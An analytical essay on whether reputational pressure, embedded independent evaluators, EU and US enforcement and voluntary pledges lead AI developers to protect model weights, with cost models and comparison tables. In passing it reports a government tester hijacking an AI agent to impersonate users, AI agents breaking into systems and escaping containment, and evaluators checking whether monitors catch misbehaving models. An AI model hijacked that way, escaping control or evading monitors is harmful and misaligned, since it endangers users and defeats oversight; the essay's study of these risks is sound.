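Public pressure has led AI developers to make promises and let in outside researchers, but there is much less evidence that it has improved their security. The clearest recent test began on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic gave one team broad access about a month later. OpenAI took two months and gave much less access.

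Without a fine, a developer that breaks a promise mainly risks its reputation. A damaged reputation can cost it money if customers leave, investors or insurers demand better terms, employees resign or speak out, or a rival looks more careful.

### Customers, investors and insurers

Customers could hurt a developer badly by leaving, but they can't see how it protects its model weights. There seems to be no public case of a developer improving its weight security after customers left over it.

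Developers have a stronger commercial reason to fix flaws that could harm customers directly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI, a US government testing body, found in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online for its users. CAISI combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, which let it control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says its work with government testers led to real security improvements. But the pressure came from testers the company was working with, and customers played no visible part.

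Investors can push a developer toward stronger security or away from it. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to avoid a scandal, but its investors also profit if it releases better models sooner. There is no public sign that investors made Anthropic change a security measure.

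An insurer could be stricter, because it would have to pay for some of the damage. It could inspect a developer's defences before agreeing to cover theft, and charge more if they were weak. There seems to be no public example of an insurer doing this for model weights.

### Does a breach cost enough for long enough?

Researchers often estimate what a breach costs a company by comparing its share price around the announcement with the wider market. This method is poorly suited to the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, because the company had no publicly traded shares at the time. A fall in share price also doesn't show whether a company later improved its security.

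The longer customers would stay away after a breach, the more a company should spend to prevent one. Suppose a developer would lose $100 million in profit for each year its customers stayed away, and a security programme costing $30 million a year would cut the annual chance of a breach from 10% to 4%. If customers came back after one year, the programme would save an average of $6 million a year, far less than it costs. They would have to stay away for five years for the company to break even. The company would have even less reason to pay for the programme if it expected to keep a theft secret.

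A brief fall in the share price matters most to a company that is about to sell shares. If it planned to raise $20 billion and the price fell by 5%, selling the same number of shares would raise $1 billion less. Pressure from investors may therefore be strongest just before a sale and weaken afterwards.

Organisations sometimes improve their security after incidents that do them little harm. METR, which holds some AI developers' confidential information, disclosed two incidents of its own in August (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left open by mistake. METR considered both near misses and had already increased its spending on security when it told the public. Fear of a worse breach explains the increase better than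 public criticism does.

### Can employees make a company change?

Employees often know more than customers about whether their company is keeping its promises, and a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. In 2024 Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company had broken a promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reaffirmed the promise, but only in words. According to The Decoder, he also said that in May OpenAI had removed contract clauses that let it take back employees' stock options and required them to stay silent. Removing the clauses was a real change that may help employees expose weak security, though it was not itself a security measure.

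Employees may also have influenced Anthropic's promise of September 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, made it in an essay calling for slower AI development, after researchers had left the company and warned about the dangers of AI. But that summer's break-ins by AI agents had given him another reason to act.

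OpenAI's employees now have more reason to be cautious. In the autumn, the company dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, Balesni says his former colleagues are afraid to speak, which makes it less likely that anyone outside will hear about a weakness.

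### What did Anthropic and OpenAI do about their promises?

OpenAI had faced criticism over Hugging Face for weeks, but Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" only after Anthropic had made its own promise. The timing suggests that competition played a part. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The accord included a looser pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

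The table compares what Anthropic gave METR in October with the terms OpenAI announced on 16 November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Teams from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Office space, company computers and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data and records for each assignment; no access to Slack, the staff messaging system |
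| Conversations with staff | Open, except on customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Apollo can speak with approved staff and ask to speak with others |
| Publication | Anthropic can't block it, but can remove information in narrow categories | Apollo will publish two reports, with possible redactions; Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

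Anthropic appears to have largely kept its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as employee-like, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. These terms are better than those for an earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Those reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, although it removed nothing from it.

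Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners that supervisors place inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Unlike a bank, which doesn't choose its supervisor, Anthropic chose METR and decides which other organisations get the same access. Some get less access. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

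Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, is less independent. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, though developers give it free use of their models.

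OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Its assessors can study some sensitive material, but they have to work without Slack and get approval to speak with most employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that an employee would not normally face these restrictions. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

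The assignments are also short. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI. Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks, and a longer one is planned for early 2027. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR and a fellow researcher had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was sometimes wrong or missing key details.

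In 2023, leading developers made a similar promise to let the British government test their models. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through by June 2024, but that it was uncertain whether OpenAI had given access before a release. Outsiders may need months to find out whether a company that matched a rival's announcement within a day also matched its actions.

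Rivals can also reveal problems. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. The tests covered the models' behaviour, and neither company had to show the other its defences. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in had a more practical effect, because it prompted the review that led Anthropic to isolate its riskiest tests. This is the best evidence that one rival changed another's security, although Anthropic had learned of a danger as well as coming under pressure.

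### Would the evaluators notice weak security?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has specifically asked its evaluators to check how well it protects its model weights, though they might find some weaknesses. OpenAI's four assignments mostly concern whether its models misbehave and whether its tests and monitors would detect it. thezvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR has broader freedom to examine Anthropic's safety practices, which could include security.

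Some outside security testing began before the September promises. METR lists a test from March 2026 in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The promise may have helped by giving METR wider access and more freedom to publish, but it would be wrong to credit it with every weakness METR finds from now on.

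No published report yet shows what the new access can reveal. A separate METR assessment, published on 5 November, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said work on the assessment had begun well before the promise of embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's investigation of Anthropic's hacking incidents is also separate from that assessment. The investigation is likely to reveal more about security.

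The November assessment shows that an evaluator can publicly disagree with a developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. McCandlish responded with another promise, that Anthropic would do its own analysis and take new steps to strengthen security, and the public could see no other result of METR's criticism that day.

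Outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said publishing the details would help other developers go faster. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evidence about risk should be public, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This argument is weaker for weight security, because an evaluator can count the people able to copy the weights, or test the security by trying to copy them, and publish the result without relying much on private judgement.

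### Ten companies and the British privacy regulator

A regulator's criticism may have more effect than a journalist's. On 8 October 2026 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said ten AI companies had changed, or promised to change, their practices after it urged them to. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

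The ICO's total combines finished work with promises. The changes include clearer information about how companies use personal data, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. But in its published account, the ICO doesn't say which company made which changes or which changes are complete, so some of the ten companies may have changed nothing yet. The ICO says it is monitoring their progress.

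Even if companies completed the changes, that would be weak evidence that promises work without fines, because the ICO can fine companies that break data protection law. It has also opened formal investigations into X and xAI over the Grok chatbot, which gives other developers a reason to cooperate. Some companies might also have made the changes anyway. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford raised the same doubt about the White House commitments in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024).

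The changes concern privacy, which overlaps only partly with model security. The ICO warned that attackers may be able to extract training data from a model, including passwords and the keys that give software access to other systems. Removing such data before training would make some attacks harder, but a developer could satisfy the ICO about personal data and still leave its model's weights easy to steal.

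### Does criticism punish the companies that disclose most?

A developer that publishes its failures gives critics something to quote. Because Anthropic disclosed its incidents, Casar could criticise how long the first had gone undetected. Letting METR study its research led to headlines about how fast Anthropic was developing AI while calling for a slowdown. A company that had not allowed outside study would have avoided those headlines, even if it was developing AI just as fast.

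Precise promises carry a similar risk, and other companies could reasonably conclude from OpenAI's experience that vague ones are safer. Critics could show that OpenAI had fallen short because Altman had promised employee-like access. If he had promised only to work more closely with outside experts, the same four agreements would have looked like a success. OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise when it announced them. It cited the White House accord, which has looser wording that OpenAI has plausibly met.

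However, developers don't always fare better with critics by disclosing less. Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of its own lapses and still came first in the July 2026 safety index. Mother Jones criticised OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire because its terms were vague. Anthropic also gave METR more access after the summer's criticism, whereas we would expect it to give less if it had learned from that criticism to keep quiet. These cases come from two companies already under close scrutiny, so they are weak evidence about developers that publish almost nothing.

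The rules for evaluators can put pressure on companies that withhold information. METR may say whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

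Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests that critics might ask how often companies revise their early safety policies and whether they resolve the open questions they list, instead of attacking the policies for lack of rigour. This would reward companies for admitting a problem and then fixing it. Critics would still need to check the revisions, since a company can revise a policy to make it weaker. They would also need to give the lowest marks to companies that publish nothing, because otherwise companies could still avoid criticism most safely by saying as little as possible.

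## What do legal penalties add to the same commitments?

Legal penalties let officials demand information that companies could withhold under a voluntary promise, but it is too early to tell whether they have made AI developers more secure. The European Union gained the power to fine developers of the most capable models on 2 August 2026. Four months later, it had questioned several of them and fined none. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic but had not accused either of breaking the law. So far, the new laws have more clearly changed what developers publish than how they protect their model weights.

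### Four ways to make a promise binding

A promise can acquire legal force through a statute, a regulator or a contract, and each route punishes a different failure.

| Route | What can bring a penalty | What the company can still get away with |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires adequate security | Weak security | Whatever the regulator accepts as adequate |
| A law requires the company to follow the policy it publishes | Breaking the policy | Leaving a safeguard out of the policy |
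| A regulator treats a false security claim as deception | Claiming a safeguard that doesn't exist | Weak security that it never described |
| A contract includes the promise | Breaking the promise to that customer | Harm to people who have no contract |

Suppose a developer announces that two people must approve every copy of its weights, then lets one engineer copy them without a second person's approval. The developer has broken its published policy and made a false claim, so either of the middle two routes could apply. If it had promised only an "appropriately secure environment", as the White House signatories did in 2023, a regulator would struggle to prove that it had broken its promise. Only a law on security itself would let the regulator ask whether one engineer should be able to copy the weights.

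Contracts are better suited to security measures that protect the buyer. A federal agency or bank choosing an AI supplier has more reason to insist on quick patching, which protects its own data, than on stronger protection of the supplier's model weights.

### The EU's law and its voluntary code

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk", meaning those that are very capable or have an unusually large effect on the EU market. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive arm.

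"Adequate" could mean many things, so 13 independent experts wrote a Code of Practice with more detail. The Code's chapter on safety and security asks companies to protect their models and physical infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access or release throughout a model's life, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The measures depend on a "Security Goal", and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four things they include:

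- making vulnerabilities harder to exploit
- keeping intruders out of the network
- protecting the weights of unreleased models
- guarding against insider threats

This list resembles the White House pledge, but the Code adds two useful things. First, companies that sign it recognise that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art (European Commission, 2025), so what counts as enough should rise as the best developers improve. Second, they must describe the measures they have implemented and those they have only planned (METR, 2025). An official can then ask which measures already exist.

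Companies must obey the Act but can choose whether to sign the Code. A company that doesn't sign can show compliance in another way, and the European Commission expects it to report how it plans to. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta declined to sign, saying the Code restricts innovation. The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

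The main reward for signing the Code is a clearer idea of what the regulator will accept. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted that companies that decline don't get the legal certainty offered to signatories. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Code puts more pressure on companies than an ordinary pledge does, but a large company could still refuse to sign, as Meta did.

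The Act's duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. A developer with €20 billion in sales could pay up to €600 million.

Even a fine of that size may not deter the developer if the regulator rarely finds weak security. Suppose this developer could save €50 million a year by protecting its weights poorly. If the regulator had a 5% chance of discovering this each year and always imposed the maximum fine, the expected fine would be €30 million a year, so the developer would save money by taking the risk. With a 20% chance, the expected fine would be €120 million a year, and better security would be cheaper.

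### What came of the August requests?

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in dealings with the office, describes the office's approach before that month as very cooperative.

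In its requests about security, the AI Office asked developers how they protected their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, used outside evaluators, and monitored models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the Commission did not name the recipients, though they included developers of some of the most advanced models. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright and training data.

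Each request had to set a deadline for the reply and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Under the White House commitments, a signatory could submit a progress report that nearly repeated its pledge and risk only criticism. A company that gave the AI Office such an answer could be fined for omitting information the office had requested.

The companies replied, but on 9 November the AI Office was still analysing their answers, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, quoted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The office has not published any findings about how well a developer protects its weights, so the public knows little more about weight security than it did before August.

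The Commission has moved faster on that summer's break-ins by AI agents. By early November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported from unnamed sources that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

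Virkkunen's comments also show the limits of a legal duty to report. She said OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A fine can discourage a company from hiding incidents, but the company can't report those it hasn't noticed.

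### Two obstacles to enforcement

It is unclear how far the Act covers a model still in testing. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

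This matters for theft because a developer's newest model may be the most valuable one to steal, and may spend months inside the company before release. On the official's reading, the AI Office might have to wait until a thief had used the stolen model in Europe. But the Code covers the weights of unreleased models, and KultureGeek notes that the Act requires developers to assess risks that arise during development. A court may have to decide which reading is right.

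The AI Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. But they must cover every kind of safety risk at every developer with a systemic-risk model, whereas each large euro-area bank has its own team of supervisors.

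In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to develop the capacity to verify them. The AI Office can already evaluate a model itself if a company's answers are insufficient. An evaluation would help it find out whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, but not how many employees can copy the model's weights. For that, the office would need to see access records or have someone test the company's defences.

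### California turns a policy into a duty

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face civil penalties. Companies made a similar promise in Seoul, but it wasn't legally binding, and a company that ignored its own framework faced no penalty.

The weakness of this approach is that the company still writes the framework. The state can act if the company promises a strong insider programme and doesn't build one, but it has less to enforce if the company promises less. Anthropic keeps its framework for California separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy and the accompanying roadmap, which may leave some of its more ambitious security goals, such as work on isolated networks, without legal force. There is a good reason to separate them, because a company might never set an experimental goal if it faced a penalty for missing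 it.

Developers can use much of the same work for California's SB 53 and the EU's Code. METR has published a model framework that companies can adapt, and a later version marks which requirements come from the Code and which from SB 53. The METR (2025) framework includes encryption of unreleased weights, a more precise commitment than the White House pledge. New York's state law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so we can't yet learn from it how penalties affect developers.

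### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even though no federal law sets security standards for AI developers. A company may be free to say nothing about its security, but if it makes a false claim that misleads customers, the FTC can treat it as deception. A voluntary promise therefore has some legal force if it is specific enough that it could be false.

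The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies. According to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, and could lead to civil penalties. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing material and privacy policies, which would help it compare what the companies said with what they did.

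On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had not announced a date for the testimony or any action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The public account contains no mention of the FTC examining how the companies protect their model weights.

States can also sue AI developers under consumer protection law, without waiting for a special AI law. For example, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October. They argue that ChatGPT harms minors, so the case is unlikely to reveal much about theft.

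### Have developers changed anything because of the law?

The timing of xAI's safety framework is the best sign that the law changed a developer's behaviour. After missing two earlier deadlines, xAI said on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety and security chapter of the EU Code. The EU AI Act's duties began two days later, and xAI published the framework on 20 August.

xAI is only one company, and its August framework committed it to little. It might also have published the framework then without the EU's rules. Still, the Future of Life Institute noticed a similar pattern among the leading developers. A few people can write a framework in weeks, while strong protection against insiders may take years to build, so we expect laws to change documents before they change security.

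The timing of changes in actual security is much harder to interpret. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra five days after EU fines became possible. But OpenAI had stopped its riskiest research, and Anthropic had moved engineers to security work, before the Commission could fine anyone. Both companies knew when fines would become possible, so the prospect of a fine may have played some part, though neither has said that it did.

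Comparing companies that signed the Code with those that didn't would not solve this problem, because the Act covers both Meta, which didn't sign, and OpenAI, which did. A fairer comparison would be between companies whose models only just count as a systemic risk and companies whose models fall just below the threshold. Even then, researchers would need both groups' security records from before August 2025.

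The AI Office could use the answers it already holds to count how many of the developers that responded in August encrypt their weights, run an insider threat programme or have had an outsider test their defences. It could ask the same questions again in August 2027 and publish both sets of totals without naming a company or helping a thief. The totals would be more convincing if the office checked some of the answers itself.

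### Better security or more careful wording?

A fine makes the developer pay for some of the harm that weak security could do to others. It can also help a security team persuade the rest of the company. An engineer who wants to delay a launch can point to a possible €600 million fine instead of possible bad press, and the company's lawyers are likely to agree.

Data protection offers some support for this view, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. The ten AI companies that changed their privacy practices, or promised to, were dealing with a British regulator that can fine them but had not announced a fine against any of them. This suggests that the possibility of a fine can influence companies before the regulator imposes one, though some of them might have made the changes anyway.

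The main worry is that companies will focus on avoiding penalties instead of preventing theft of their models. This is most likely when the law punishes false statements but not silence. Vague promises already attract less criticism than precise ones and also give the FTC less to check, so a cautious lawyer might recommend saying only that the company "takes security seriously", even if its security is excellent.

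A duty to report incidents can have a similar effect. Data breach laws commonly require a company to tell the authorities or the people affected, and the AI Act has a similar duty to report serious incidents. A company that invests in monitoring finds more incidents to report, so it may look worse than one that rarely checks. In the United States, a task force that the FTC's chairman helps lead has ordered AI companies to report security incidents immediately. Infobae cites a report that Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed such notices in some cases.

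Investigations might also make companies less willing to give outsiders access. The FTC's inquiry covers METR, which both companies had used to analyse their incidents. A developer that expects officials to demand its evaluators' notes has a reason to show the evaluators less. This doesn't seem to have happened yet at Anthropic, which gave METR much broader access in October, during the investigation. Anthropic did so even though it warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design.

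Regulators can reduce these problems by choosing carefully what they punish. They could penalize a company much less for an incident it found and reported within days than for one it missed for months because it had no monitoring, which would give companies a financial reason to look for incidents. They could also require every large developer to answer the same specific security questions confidentially, so that a company couldn't lower its risk of a fine by writing a vaguer policy.

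## Under what conditions does a promise without a fine hold?

A company is likely to keep a promise without a fine if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it would. Research on pollution and industrial standards suggests that companies keep these promises more often when outsiders check on them and a regulator could step in. The six technology companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 agreed to outside checks, but they don't have to publish the results and face no penalty if the results are bad.

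### When does keeping a promise pay?

A company that cares only about money gains by keeping its promise if

C < B + (d × L) + (s × R)

- C is the cost of keeping the promise.
- B is the benefit the company gets from the security itself, such as a lower risk of theft.
- d is the chance that someone detects a broken promise, and L is what the company then loses.
- s is how much a broken promise raises the chance of regulation, and R is what regulation would cost the company.

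Suppose a developer has promised to keep its model weights inside a locked-down computer system. The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, to compare a low chance of detection with a higher one.

| | 20% chance of detection | 50% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from the security itself | 15 | 15 |
| Expected loss from detection | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 |
| Expected cost of regulation | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
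| Total reason to keep the promise | 35 | 50 |
| Cost of keeping it | 40 | 40 |
| Decision | Break it | Keep it |

The developer would gain nothing by breaking its promise if the chance of detection were 30%. At a 20% chance, it would break even if its loss from detection were 75 instead of 50, or if breaking the promise raised the chance of regulation by 15 percentage points instead of 10. A government that can't inspect a company can therefore still influence it by making regulation more likely if the company breaks its promise.

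If the security itself were worth 45 to the developer, it would build the system even without a promise. If it had made one, it would comply fully, but the promise would have had no effect. A promise can change the decision only when the private benefit is smaller than the cost, as it is here, and the other pressures make up the difference.

The regulatory term comes from research on pollution. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) examined agreements that polluters make under the threat of a law. A polluter generally agrees to larger cuts when a law is more likely, as Segerson and Miceli had found in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997). They also found that a regulator and a single polluter can always reach an agreement that suits both. An agreement is therefore weak evidence of serious effort, because a company that expects no law may sign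 one that requires very little.

Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, applied similar reasoning to a food company that can adopt safety measures now or wait. If there is no chance of regulation or a subsidy, the company adopts them only if the extra sales and lower expected losses from contamination cover the cost. If regulation is certain, it adopts them even when those gains don't cover the cost, because it would have to take the same measures anyway, at the same or higher cost and with less goodwill.

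The inequality above extends this reasoning in two ways. First, it includes what a developer loses by breaking a promise. An AI developer that signs a pledge and does nothing can lose customers or staff when they find out, even if nobody has stolen anything. Segerson's model has no such loss because the food company either adopts the measures or doesn't. Second, the inequality counts only how much breaking the promise raises the chance of regulation. A developer that keeps its promise may still face a law because its rivals broke theirs, whereas Segerson assumes that a company that acts voluntarily avoids regulation.

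### What does the model leave out?

Lawmakers are unlikely to respond to a broken promise that nobody has noticed. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would therefore probably raise the chance of regulation too, so the example may understate the value of inspection. Companies can also lower both chances by wording a promise vaguely or lobbying against a law. *Non-binding voluntary agreements* (2007) concludes that governments should use such agreements selectively, after considering the industry and how much influence lobbyists have on Congress.

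The model also leaves out free-riding, in which a company benefits from its rivals' efforts without making its own. A law would probably apply to every developer. If the law would cost each of six developers 100, a broken promise that makes the law 10 percentage points more likely has an expected cost of 60 for the group, but the company that breaks the promise counts only its own 10. In the example with 20% detection, that company saves 5 and imposes an expected cost of 50 on its rivals.

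An agreement can hold even when some firms free-ride. In an example from *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003), two identical factories each emit 10 units of pollution, and the government will tax both unless they cut the total from 20 to 16. If each cuts 2 units, each earns $96. If one cuts all 4, it earns $84 and the other earns $100. If neither cuts voluntarily, the tax leaves each with $64. One factory therefore makes all the cuts, because $84 is better than $64, and the other free-rides. They meet the target, but the cuts cost $16 in total instead of the $8 they would cost under the tax.

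A stricter target makes the agreement more fragile. If the factories had to cut the total to 12 units, a factory that made the whole cut itself would earn $36, the same as under the tax, so it would gain nothing by saving the agreement.

An AI company can't make up for another's weak protection of its model weights, whereas a factory can cut its pollution further when its neighbour cuts less. If several developers have similarly capable models, a thief can target the least protected one. An agreement on weight security could therefore fail even if most of the companies kept it.

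A promise can also fail because the developer doesn't know what it will cost to keep. Suppose the developer learns only after signing whether the locked-down system will cost 20 or 60, with equal chances, so the average is still 40. It will keep its promise if the cost is 20 and break it if the cost is 60, whether its total reason to keep the promise is 35 or 50. Raising detection from 20% to 50% therefore no longer affects whether it keeps the promise. Developers can reduce this problem by first promising a plan with a cost estimate and later promising the measure itself, as Anthropic tried to do with its work on isolated networks.

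Finally, the model treats a company as a single person who weighs average gains and losses, but companies have managers with interests of their own. A manager whose bonus depends on this month's launch may care little about a scandal that could happen after she has left.

### Which conditions have evidence behind them?

Some of the best evidence is for outside checks. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, and found that organisations were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Watching competitors probably helps because a company is less afraid of falling behind if its rivals can't easily cut corners either.

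A certified company may still comply poorly if nobody keeps checking. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China certified to international management standards. The companies still chose how far to comply, based partly on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, and what sanctions they expected customers to impose. An AI developer could similarly pass one audit and then let its security weaken.

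There is also evidence that a credible threat of regulation helps. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* reports that voluntary commitments did little to reduce emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. Segerson's (2018) review of this research, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who argue that voluntary approaches work best with a strong threat behind them.

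But governments often turn to voluntary programmes when that threat is weak. Most such programmes dealt with pollutants that governments had not yet regulated and might struggle to get the legal authority to regulate, according to the magazine Resources (2007). The White House was in a similar position when it asked AI companies for promises in 2023, because Congress had passed no law on the security of their models.

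Short and Toffel found that organisations were more likely to follow through on self-regulation if they had adopted it without an explicit threat of sanctions. This complicates the argument for threats, but it may not contradict Segerson and Miceli, because a possible law for a whole industry is different from a threat to punish a particular company. A manager who signs a commitment to get out of trouble may lose interest once the trouble has passed. Alternatively, the organisations that volunteered without a threat may have been keener from the start.

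Two other points make it harder to apply these results to AI. The facilities that Short and Toffel studied already had to obey the Clean Air Act, which regulators could enforce, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace such enforcement. They also found that organisations with a poor record of compliance were much less likely to keep their commitments. A voluntary agreement may therefore have the least effect on a company like xAI, which had already missed two dates for its safety framework.

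The evidence for setting a measurable duty and a date comes from weaker comparisons. US agencies told to install specific patches by set dates did better than other organisations, while most signatories of the broader software pledge had no progress report on the government's list. But officials also watched the agencies more closely. A measurable duty makes a broken promise easier to detect, though a company can meet it without becoming much safer. For example, a developer that promises to give no more than 50 employees access to its weights could comply by giving access to automated accounts that many more employees can control. A date has a similar weakness if the company can move it.

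Naming a responsible executive is sensible, but there is little direct evidence that it works. It could help when a manager cares more about a launch than a later scandal, but only if the named executive can delay the launch and loses something if the company breaks its promise.

Escalation means the consequences grow if a company doesn't correct a failure. Bank supervisors can do this by inspecting more often or demanding more capital. For AI developers, an authority could start with routine inspections and threaten penalties only after a company missed a repair deadline. This sequence would fit Short and Toffel's findings on both surveillance and threats, although they didn't test it.

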